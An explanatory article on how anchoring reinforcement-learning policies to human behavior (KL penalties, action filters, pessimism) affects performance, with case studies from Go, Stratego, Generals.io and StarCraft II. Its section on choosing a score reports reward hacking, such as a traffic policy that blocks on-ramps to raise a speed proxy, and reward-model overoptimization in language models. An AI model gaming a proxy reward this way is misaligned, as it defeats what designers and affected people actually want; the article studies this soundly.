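# The performance cost of keeping learned policies close to human behavior

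## How a policy is held close to human behavior, and how the cost is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a program that plays Go, the actions are moves and the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For a chatbot, the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, which researchers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

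A policy that learns from reward alone may behave unlike any person. That can be an advantage in a board game, but it is dangerous on the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive there backwards. In language, the result can be useless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, so it never writes anything else.

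Designers who want to avoid this keep the policy close to a fixed, human-like policy, called the anchor policy or, in language-model research, the reference model. They usually make the anchor by behavioral cloning, which means training a network to predict what people did. Anchoring is any method that keeps the learner near human behavior throughout training or use. It lowers performance whenever the best available action is one that people rarely take. The cost of anchoring is how much worse a system performs with the anchor than without it. This cost can be negative, because an anchor sometimes improves performance.

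### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

Most RLHF systems, as of 2026, anchor the policy with a penalty on KL divergence, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write h(a) for the probability that the anchor gives to action a, and π(a) for the learner's probability. Then

D(π‖h) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / h(a) )

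where the sum runs over all the actions. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. A policy that always takes an action to which the anchor gives probability p lies ln(1/p) nats away, so certainty about rare actions is expensive, though the expense grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

Under a KL penalty, the learner maximizes its expected reward minus β times this divergence. According to Korbak and colleagues, the coefficient β sets how much reward justifies moving a given distance from the anchor, and some reward almost always has to be given up. In a language model, the penalty accumulates over the text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the program computes the difference between the learner's and the anchor's log-probabilities at each token,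 while the reward model's score normally arrives once, at the end. A 500-token answer that diverges by 0.02 nats per token therefore accumulates 10 nats in total, even if none of its words is surprising.

The best policy under the penalty has an exact formula, and the derivation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out in full, takes a few lines. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / h(a) )

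subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − β [ ln( π(a) / h(a) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Since λ and β are the same for every action, ln( π(a) / h(a) ) equals r(a)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π(a) = h(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the anchor's probability, multiply it by the exponential of reward over coefficient, and normalize. A large β leaves the anchor almost as it was, and a small one concentrates the policy on the highest reward. An action to which the anchor gives exactly zero stays at zero whatever it would earn.

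Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result without calculus. Substituting the formula for π into the penalized objective shows that any policy q scores β ln Z − β D(q‖π). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = π, so only π achieves the highest score. Dymetman traces the exponential form to control theory, where Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) found it independently, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret the exponential form as Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

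### A worked example: move 37

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played, "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", according to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page about the program. To see what a KL penalty would have done to such a move, we can treat that figure as the anchor's probability and suppose that the move adds 5 percentage points of win probability over the alternatives, which are all equally good. Both the 5 points and the penalty are invented for the example.

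With β at 0.01, the reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the move's weight by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. With β at 0.005, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the policy plays the move about 69% of the time.

| Coefficient β | Chance of playing the move | Divergence from the anchor (nats) | Win probability gained, out of 5 points |
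|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.0025 | over 99.9% | 9.2 | 5.0 |

Halving the coefficient β from 0.02 to 0.01 recovers almost none of the available gain, but halving it again to 0.005 recovers two thirds. The turning point comes where the move's advantage equals β times ln(10,000). This logarithm, about 9.2 nats, is also the divergence from human play of a policy that always plays the move. At β = 0.01, a move that people play once in 10,000 times would have to add 9.2 percentage points of win probability for the policy to play it half the time. A move that people play once in a hundred times would need to add only 4.6.

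The penalty depends only on how rare an action is. A blunder with a 1 in 10,000 chance receives the same 9.2-nat penalty as an equally rare brilliant action, and only the reward term distinguishes them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the penalty in general for controlling how far the policy moves while penalizing all deviations uniformly.

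KL divergence is also asymmetric, so a coefficient means little unless the direction of the divergence is known. The usual penalty in RLHF averages over what the learner does. In their work on driving, Cornelisse and colleagues use D(h‖π), which averages over what the anchor does. This version penalizes the learner for dropping things that people do, but hardly penalizes it for taking up something they seldom do. In the move 37 example with β = 0.01, the best policy under this version plays the move about 80% of the time, compared with 1.5% under the usual penalty. It never plays the move with certainty, because the divergence becomes infinite if a common human move has zero probability.

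### Filters and pessimism

An action filter forbids every action whose probability under the anchor falls below a threshold. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the permitted set as the actions with h(a) > ε, where ε is the threshold. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the filter forbids move 37 regardless of β or the size of the move's advantage, even if it would win the game immediately. But the filter permits a move that people play one time in 500, and the learner may then play it every time without penalty.

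Mao and colleagues regard this kind of limit as the least restrictive of those in common use, because it lets the learner pick the best thing that people do even when most of what they do is poor, whereas a limit on divergence ties the learner to people's average behavior. They prove that if the divergence from the recorded behavior is at most 2ε, the policy's expected total reward exceeds that of the recorded behavior by at most 2·R·√ε / (1−γ)². Here R is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount on future rewards, and ε now sets the size of the limit rather than a threshold. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, no policy can collect more than 100R in total, so the formula rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.000025. Even so, how well a policy can do under a divergence limit does depend on the average quality of the recorded behavior. A filter avoids that dependence but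 needs a good estimate of how likely people are to take each action, which is hard to get when situations are complex and human behavior is varied.

Pessimism lowers the learner's estimate of what an unfamiliar action is worth. It matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the system learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try anything new. The data corrects estimates only for actions that appear in the record. The network extrapolates the rest, so a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick the one with the largest error. *LASER* (2026) lists three remedies, which are the same three ways of anchoring: a penalty on statistical distance from the recorded behavior, pessimistic value estimates, and restriction to actions that the record supports. If nobody in the record played anything like move 37, and pessimism lowers its estimate by more than 5 points,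 the learner won't play it. Mao and colleagues class methods that lower the values of the learner's own actions and raise those of recorded ones as implicit divergence limits, because they pull the policy toward the record.

### Starting from human data is something else

All three devices act for as long as the system is learning or running. Many systems only start from human data. Their developers first train a network to imitate people, then use reinforcement learning to maximize reward without keeping the network close to human behavior. People often describe both approaches as "using human data", so it is easy to mistake a starting point for a lasting constraint and to blame or credit that constraint for the results.

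Starting from a human-like policy and using a penalty to stay close to one are separate choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, began every run from a language model that had learned from human demonstrations, but set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. Without the penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving policy from scratch and penalized it throughout training for diverging from a frozen model of human driving.

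Starting from a human-like policy keeps a learner somewhat close to human behavior, even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared language models and a robot controller trained with a reward for success and no KL penalty with models fine-tuned on fixed examples. At the same skill on the new task, the reinforcement learners had moved much less from their starting point, because a reinforcement learner practices on its own output. A learner that starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37 will try it about once in 10,000 visits to the position, and no reward can reinforce the move until it does. A human start can therefore delay the discovery of a good unusual action for a very long time. Once the learner has found the action, though, nothing makes it give the action up, whereas a KL penalty keeps reducing the net reward for it and a filter never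 allows it. The tendency reported in *RL's Razor* is a preference among solutions that earn the same reward, so it gives the learner no reason to reject a solution that earns more.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, does something similar to anchoring by limiting how far each update may move the policy from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues observe that this slows the drift away from the initial model. But that recent version changes as training continues, so over enough steps the policy can still end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

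### Which score to use

The reward used in training is often the wrong measure of how much an anchor reduces performance. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy for the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and average speed looks like a fair proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human traffic. But a policy trained hard on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy, which here was a model of typical human driving.

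A policy that maximizes the proxy reward without restriction scores at least as well on that proxy as one that maximizes it while anchored to human behavior. Any anchor that changes behavior will therefore look like a loss on the proxy, even if it keeps the ramps open. We need the true reward to tell whether the suppressed behavior was worth having.

In Go, the training reward and the true reward are the same, because the designers want the program to win. A perfect learner could therefore gain nothing from being anchored to human play, and if an anchored program does better, the unanchored one must have failed to find better play during training. Elsewhere, the true reward is itself a stand-in. Gao and colleagues could not afford human judges at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones as proxies for it. Laidlaw and colleagues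 did the same in their language-model test, and found that enough optimization could exploit the large model too.

### Three ways to measure the cost

The most direct way to measure the anchor's effect on performance is to train a policy with and without it and keep everything else the same. Cornelisse and colleagues did this with their driving policy, using the same simulator and the same base reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, so any difference between the two versions comes from the anchor. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in several simulators and also trained a policy on the true reward. Besides the traffic task, they used a pandemic task, where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy reward leaves out political cost, and an insulin task, where the policy sets doses and the proxy reward favors saving money. In all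 three columns, a number closer to zero is better.

| True reward earned | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Base policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a large negative cost, because the anchor prevented disaster every time. But few people would deploy the unanchored policy, so it is a weak standard of comparison. The last two rows are more informative. In traffic, the anchored policy captured about 70% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved over the base policy. In the pandemic task it captured almost none, and with insulin it did slightly worse than the base policy. In those two tasks, the penalty avoided disaster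 by blocking nearly any change to the policy. The gap between the anchored policy and the last row combines the harm done by the anchor with the harm done by the wrong reward, and a switch-off test can't separate the two. Such a test also covers only one strength of anchor, and the settings that suit training with a penalty, such as the size of each update, may not suit training without one.

Sweeping the coefficient shows how performance changes with the strength of the penalty. In *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, the model solved 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the first attempt with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 76.8%, 76.4% and 76.6%. The largest penalty therefore lowered the first-attempt score by 1.6 points and the 256-attempt score by 0.2. A sweep can also reveal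 a pattern that comparing only two settings would miss. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy succeeded most often at a different degree of pessimism from the one that kept it closest to the recorded behavior. Beyond some point, more pessimism lowered success without bringing the policy any closer to that behavior.

The result of a sweep can depend on what is held constant, however. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty merely made the score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would have done, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. A sweep at a fixed number of steps may therefore be measuring the effect of training length. Training length also mattered in the *AGPO* runs, where zero was the best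 coefficient but performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training went on for hundreds of steps. Plotting the score against divergence doesn't make different methods comparable either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement than drawing many answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

The same coefficient β may hold a policy to the anchor more strongly in one program than in another. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, only approximates the gradient of the KL penalty. The approximation is good close to the anchor. But for an action that the learner takes 10,000 times as often as the anchor does, the correct restoring force is proportional to ln(10,000), or 9.2,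 and the approximate one to just under 1, so for something like move 37 the same β pulls the learner back only about a ninth as strongly. Some developers do not fix β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes how the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β to meet it.

A sweep over constant values of the coefficient β also leaves out better ways of anchoring. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), shrinking β from one round of training to the next worked better than keeping it constant, and replacing the anchor from time to time with the current policy worked better than either. Part of the loss measured in a sweep may therefore come from keeping β and the anchor fixed, rather than from anchoring itself.

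The remaining method is to compare systems that different teams built, some with an anchor and some without. This is often the only evidence for the largest systems, because training one again without the anchor is expensive. But such systems also differ in other ways. Cornelisse and colleagues list the differences between their work and an earlier driving system that also used a KL penalty toward human behavior. The earlier anchor learned from 500,000 recorded traffic scenes, and theirs from as little as 30 minutes of driving. The earlier policy trained for 1 billion simulated steps, and theirs for 20 billion. The earlier simulator also replayed real pedestrians and cyclists during training, which exposed the policy to human behavior apart from the anchor, so nobody could tell how much of the result was due to the anchor. Those two systems shared a method, but a program with an anchor and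 one without may also differ in network, search and computing budget. A gap in strength between them bounds the performance cost of anchoring only if the other differences are small or their direction is known.

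## Go: programs trained with and without human games

Go is the best-known case in which a program became stronger after its makers removed human games from its training. DeepMind built a series of AlphaGo programs between 2015 and 2017. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Both used a policy network that DeepMind first trained to predict human experts' moves and then refined by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, and in January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

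AlphaGo Zero differed from the earlier programs in several ways besides training without human games, and those other differences account for most of the gap in performance. DeepMind instead explained the gap by saying that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American quoted at the time, which implies that human games had held the earlier programs back.

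### How search improves a policy

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate of who will win. A program could simply play the most probable move. AlphaGo Zero instead runs a tree search, which is a series of simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

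Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result after playing that move, n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves to which the network gives high probability and which the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the search starts with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts toward those with the best average results. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

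The visit counts are usually a better policy than the probabilities the search started from, because they reflect what happens several moves later. The program plays against itself, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the visit counts and its estimates of who will win match the actual results. The better network then guides the next round of searches. Search still added a great deal at the end of training, when Silver and colleagues rated the program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 with the network alone. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

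The search favors moves with a high prior probability, but the prior is the network's own latest output, which training keeps changing, so nothing holds the program near human play. DeepMind also added random noise to the prior during self-play so that the search would sometimes try moves the network rated very unlikely. The noise made up a quarter of the prior at the start of each search and was concentrated on a few moves at a time. If one of these moves worked, training would raise its probability.

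### The 2017 experiments

The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time controls used in the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialized TPU chips, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same architecture to predict moves in human games from KGS, an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, while the self-taught network's matched it 49.0% of the time. The self-taught player was weaker at first but was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177, compared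 with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

The two networks had the same architecture, so architecture does not explain the difference in their strength. However, the human-trained player used search to choose its moves but never learned from the results, so the experiment compares pure imitation with reinforcement learning. It does not measure how much performance a reinforcement-learned policy loses by staying close to human play. The KGS games were also played by amateurs, and a network trained on professional games might have done better.

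AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. It later preferred variations that professionals had not known. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting network was stronger than the first run's, yet it also matched more of the professional moves (51.3%).

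### How much of the gap is due to human data

Silver and colleagues entered the 40-day version in a tournament with its predecessors at five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo | Start of training | Network | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Human games | Older design | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Human games | Older design | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Human games | New design | Yes |
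| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Random play | New design | No |

AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but much of that lead came from the design of its network. AlphaGo Lee used two older-style convolutional networks, one to choose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero did both with a single residual network, a newer type in which shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues trained each combination of these designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so that only the design differed. The residual design added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks added around another 600.

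AlphaGo Master used the new network design and learning algorithm but, like AlphaGo Lee, started from human games. It also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features, which are inputs that encode human Go knowledge, and its rollouts, the fast simulated games that helped to evaluate positions. It was still rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, about three quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Most of that gap therefore appeared while human data was still in use, so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is very weak evidence of how much that data reduced performance.

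The remaining 327 Elo points separate AlphaGo Master from AlphaGo Zero. A player with that lead should win about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 in a match with two hours per player, so the extra thinking time did not help AlphaGo Master close the gap. This comparison is much fairer, but AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the features and the rollouts together, and any of these changes could have helped or hurt. No run changed only the starting point, so 327 Elo is a rough estimate of how much strength a program loses by starting from human games, and it could be too high or too low.

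AlphaGo Master only started from human games, so the gap also doesn't measure the cost of staying close to human play throughout training. If that start held it back, the likely reason is that the search rarely visits moves with a low prior probability, and a network first trained on human games produces self-play games full of human-like positions. More training might have closed the gap. To measure the effect of a lasting constraint, we need an experiment that keeps the human prior fixed.

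### Search with a fixed human prior

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) played chess and Go using the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but they took the prior from a network trained to imitate people and never updated that network. The Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014. For chess, they used Maia, a set of networks that imitate players at different ratings on the website Lichess.

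The constant c in the search formula then sets the strength of the anchor. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the visit counts approximately maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(h‖π)

where h is the prior and λ is roughly c/√N. This is a KL penalty in the direction that Cornelisse and colleagues used for driving, with λ in place of β, so a larger c ties the program more tightly to the human policy.

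To compare how tight the settings are, suppose that people in some position choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, as in the derivation for the usual penalty, gives π(a) = λh(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two moves are equally likely when B's win probability exceeds A's by λ times the difference in their human frequencies, or 0.4λ. Jacob and colleagues used 50 simulations per move, which makes λ about c/7. The last column below gives the lead that B needs before the search prefers it. The other columns give the measured results, and the chess figures are for Maia1900, the network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

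| c | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against the imitator | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against the imitator | Lead B needs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, no search | 57.8% | – | 53.2% | – | – |
| 10 | 58.1% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 57 |
| 5 | 58.3% | 80.5% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 29 |
| 2 | 58.5% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 11 |
| 1 | 58.1% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 6 |
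| 0.5 | 57.1% | 96.4% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 3 |

With c at 1, the program won more than 90% of its games against the plain imitator in both chess and Go, and it also predicted human moves better. Near the imitator's level, then, the program could become stronger without becoming less humanlike. This makes sense because the imitator was weaker than the players it learned from. Jacob and colleagues note that Go networks trained only to imitate top players reach no more than mid-expert level on online servers, and that Maia1900 plays hundreds of Elo below the people it imitates. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that picks moves without doing so misses things they would see. Search restores some of that calculation, so the program plays both better and more like a human.

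Other results from the same work support this explanation. In chess, search improved prediction more for stronger players than for weaker ones. For players rated around 1900, it also helped more when they had longer to calculate. The gain was about 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move.

The result depends on how resemblance is measured. The table shows how often the program's top move was the one a person played. Jacob and colleagues also computed cross-entropy, which uses the whole distribution of moves. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from human play plus a constant, so differences in one are differences in the other. In Go, with c at 2, the program was 0.026 nats closer to professional play than the imitator was. It was about level with the imitator at 1 and 0.09 nats further away at 0.5. On this measure, the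 program was already no longer closer to professional play than the imitator at the setting that won 94.6% of games.

The trade-off appears at lower values of c because professionals make mistakes too. With c at 2, the search replaces the human favorite in the invented position only for a gain of 11 points of win probability, which a professional would probably notice. At 0.5 it does so for a gain of 3, and people may routinely miss a difference that small. Correcting such mistakes makes the program stronger but less like human players. The turning point comes at a higher c for weaker players, who miss more. For chess players rated around 1100, prediction was best with c at 5 and had already fallen below the plain imitator's at 2. Jacob and colleagues also tested three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. The versions ranged from strong amateur to superhuman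 level and predicted only about 35% to 43% of the professional moves.

The sweep, which used a small search of 50 simulations and played against the imitator itself, never reached the superhuman range. With c at 1, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, like move 37, gets an exploration bonus of 0.0007 even after every other simulation has gone elsewhere. The program will hardly ever try such a move, so it can't evaluate it. A bigger search weakens the pull toward the human prior, since λ falls with the square root of the number of simulations. At 1,600 simulations, λ is less than a fifth of its value at 50. AlphaGo Lee's policy network was first trained to imitate human experts, but with a far larger search the program still found move 37.

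### What people learned from the new moves

Besides winning more games, programs that played unusual moves helped human professionals play better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate how much win probability each move gave up compared with the program's own choice. The quality of professional play stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs in 2017.

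Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves lowered the player's win probability by an average of about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterward, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

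Professionals seem to have learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves, based on several tests by Shin and colleagues of whether memorization could explain this pattern. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, and in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the earlier record hardly changed the rise in novelty.

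The evidence that AlphaGo caused the improvement is weaker, because the study compares play before and after AlphaGo without a control group of professionals who never saw the programs. The timing is still striking, since play had barely improved in the previous six decades. KataGo is also a slightly imperfect measure, because players who study with such programs may pick up their style as well as their strength. Even so, the study points to a drawback of anchoring that win rates don't measure, which is that a program held close to the human play of 2015 would have had much less to teach professionals.

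An anchor can also go out of date. The Go imitator that Jacob and colleagues used was trained on games played through 2014. If professionals now commonly play a move that was rare then, an anchor based on those games still makes the program less likely to play it.

### Superhuman play without human games in Stratego and Generals.io

In Go, both players see the whole board, and for several years it was unclear whether learning from scratch could do as well in games with much hidden information. In Stratego, one of the hardest such games, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. In 2022, DeepMind presented DeepNash, which learned Stratego entirely through self-play. It played at expert level and reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game, but the best humans remained stronger.

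*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that overtook them. It also learned from scratch, and training cost a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer could study its play between games, but Ataraxos did not adapt to his. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

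DeepNash and Ataraxos both trained without human games, so that choice can't explain why only Ataraxos surpassed the best players. Sokota and colleagues attribute its success to coordinating the size of each training update with the strength of a regularizer, a term that restrains the policy. When players hide information, self-play tends to cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. Strong regularization early in training damps these cycles, and weaker regularization later keeps the regularizer from making the final policy worse. When a human anchor improves a program's results, some of the benefit may likewise come from regularization, and a regularizer unrelated to human play might provide it too.

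*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained without human demonstrations to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Against an earlier program that had started from behavioral cloning, it won 22 games and lost one, because of a connection failure. The new program also had a different kind of network and a much faster simulator, so the score doesn't show how much the human start had hurt the earlier program's play. Straka and colleagues also tried pulling the policy toward several hand-written strategies instead of rewarding it for staying varied, but saw no improvement.

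Straka and colleagues needed a substitute for the early learning signal that human examples normally provide. In Go, even random games end with a winner, so an untrained program gets some signal from every game. In full-size Generals.io, a program that plays at random rarely captures the opponent's base, and it can't learn without captures. They solved this by starting the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and moving them further apart in stages as the program improved.

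## StarCraft II and Minecraft: when the anchor makes exploration possible

StarCraft II has the same shortage of early rewards as Generals.io, on a much larger scale. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and command up to several hundred units in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. A program takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes, choosing each from about 10^26 possibilities, before the game is won or lost. The baseline programs in *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

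Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it relied on human games throughout training, partly through a KL penalty for diverging from a network trained to imitate people. The penalty improved performance, since versions trained without it were much weaker.

### Strategies that lose before they win

The number of possible actions makes exploration hard, and so does the time it takes to learn a new strategy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and a program that handles them clumsily will lose more often than before. Reinforcement learning then makes the program less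 likely to try aircraft, long before it has practiced enough to use them well. DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes a vicious circle in which training concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve, and the others seem less and less effective because the program has abandoned them.

The formula for the best policy under the usual KL penalty shows how an anchor can break this circle. Suppose people choose aircraft in 10% of games and ground units in the rest. The learner at first wins 30% of its games with aircraft and 50% with ground units, but with practice it would win 70% with aircraft. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the choice of strategy as a single action.

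| Coefficient β | Games with aircraft at first | Games with aircraft after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005% | over 99.9% |

With β at 0.02, the learner would switch to aircraft almost completely if it could use them well, but it tries them in only about one game in 200,000 and may never get the practice. With β at 1, it gets plenty of practice but then makes little use of what it has learned. A designer could get both the practice and the switch to aircraft by starting with a strong penalty and weakening it during training.

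### How AlphaStar used human games

Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then refined it on 16,000 games won by highly rated players. They started reinforcement learning from this network's weights and used a KL penalty to pull the learner toward a frozen copy of the network throughout training.

AlphaStar also earned extra rewards for following strategies from human games. Vinyals and colleagues drew a recorded game at random and summarized it by the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and by all the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received this summary as an input, and its extra reward fell as its choices departed from the summary. Each kind of extra reward applied only a quarter of the time. In matches against people, AlphaStar received no summary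 and chose its own strategy.

AlphaStar trained against a league of past and present versions of itself. Some members of the league, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. This setup was meant to stop the cycles that self-play tends to fall into, but DeepMind thought even a strong league had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

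### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a smaller experiment, adding them one at a time. They rated each version by its games against a fixed set of test opponents. A program that never acts is rated zero, and a 200-point lead means winning about 69% of games, slightly less than the same lead would mean on the usual Elo scale.

| Training | Test Elo | Gain over the row above |
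|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitator's weights | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 | 140 |

The version without human data rated well below StarCraft's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. Starting from the imitator's weights solved that problem, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the imitator's rating. Adding the KL penalty raised that gain to 464 points, and the 380-point difference corresponds to winning about 83% of games.

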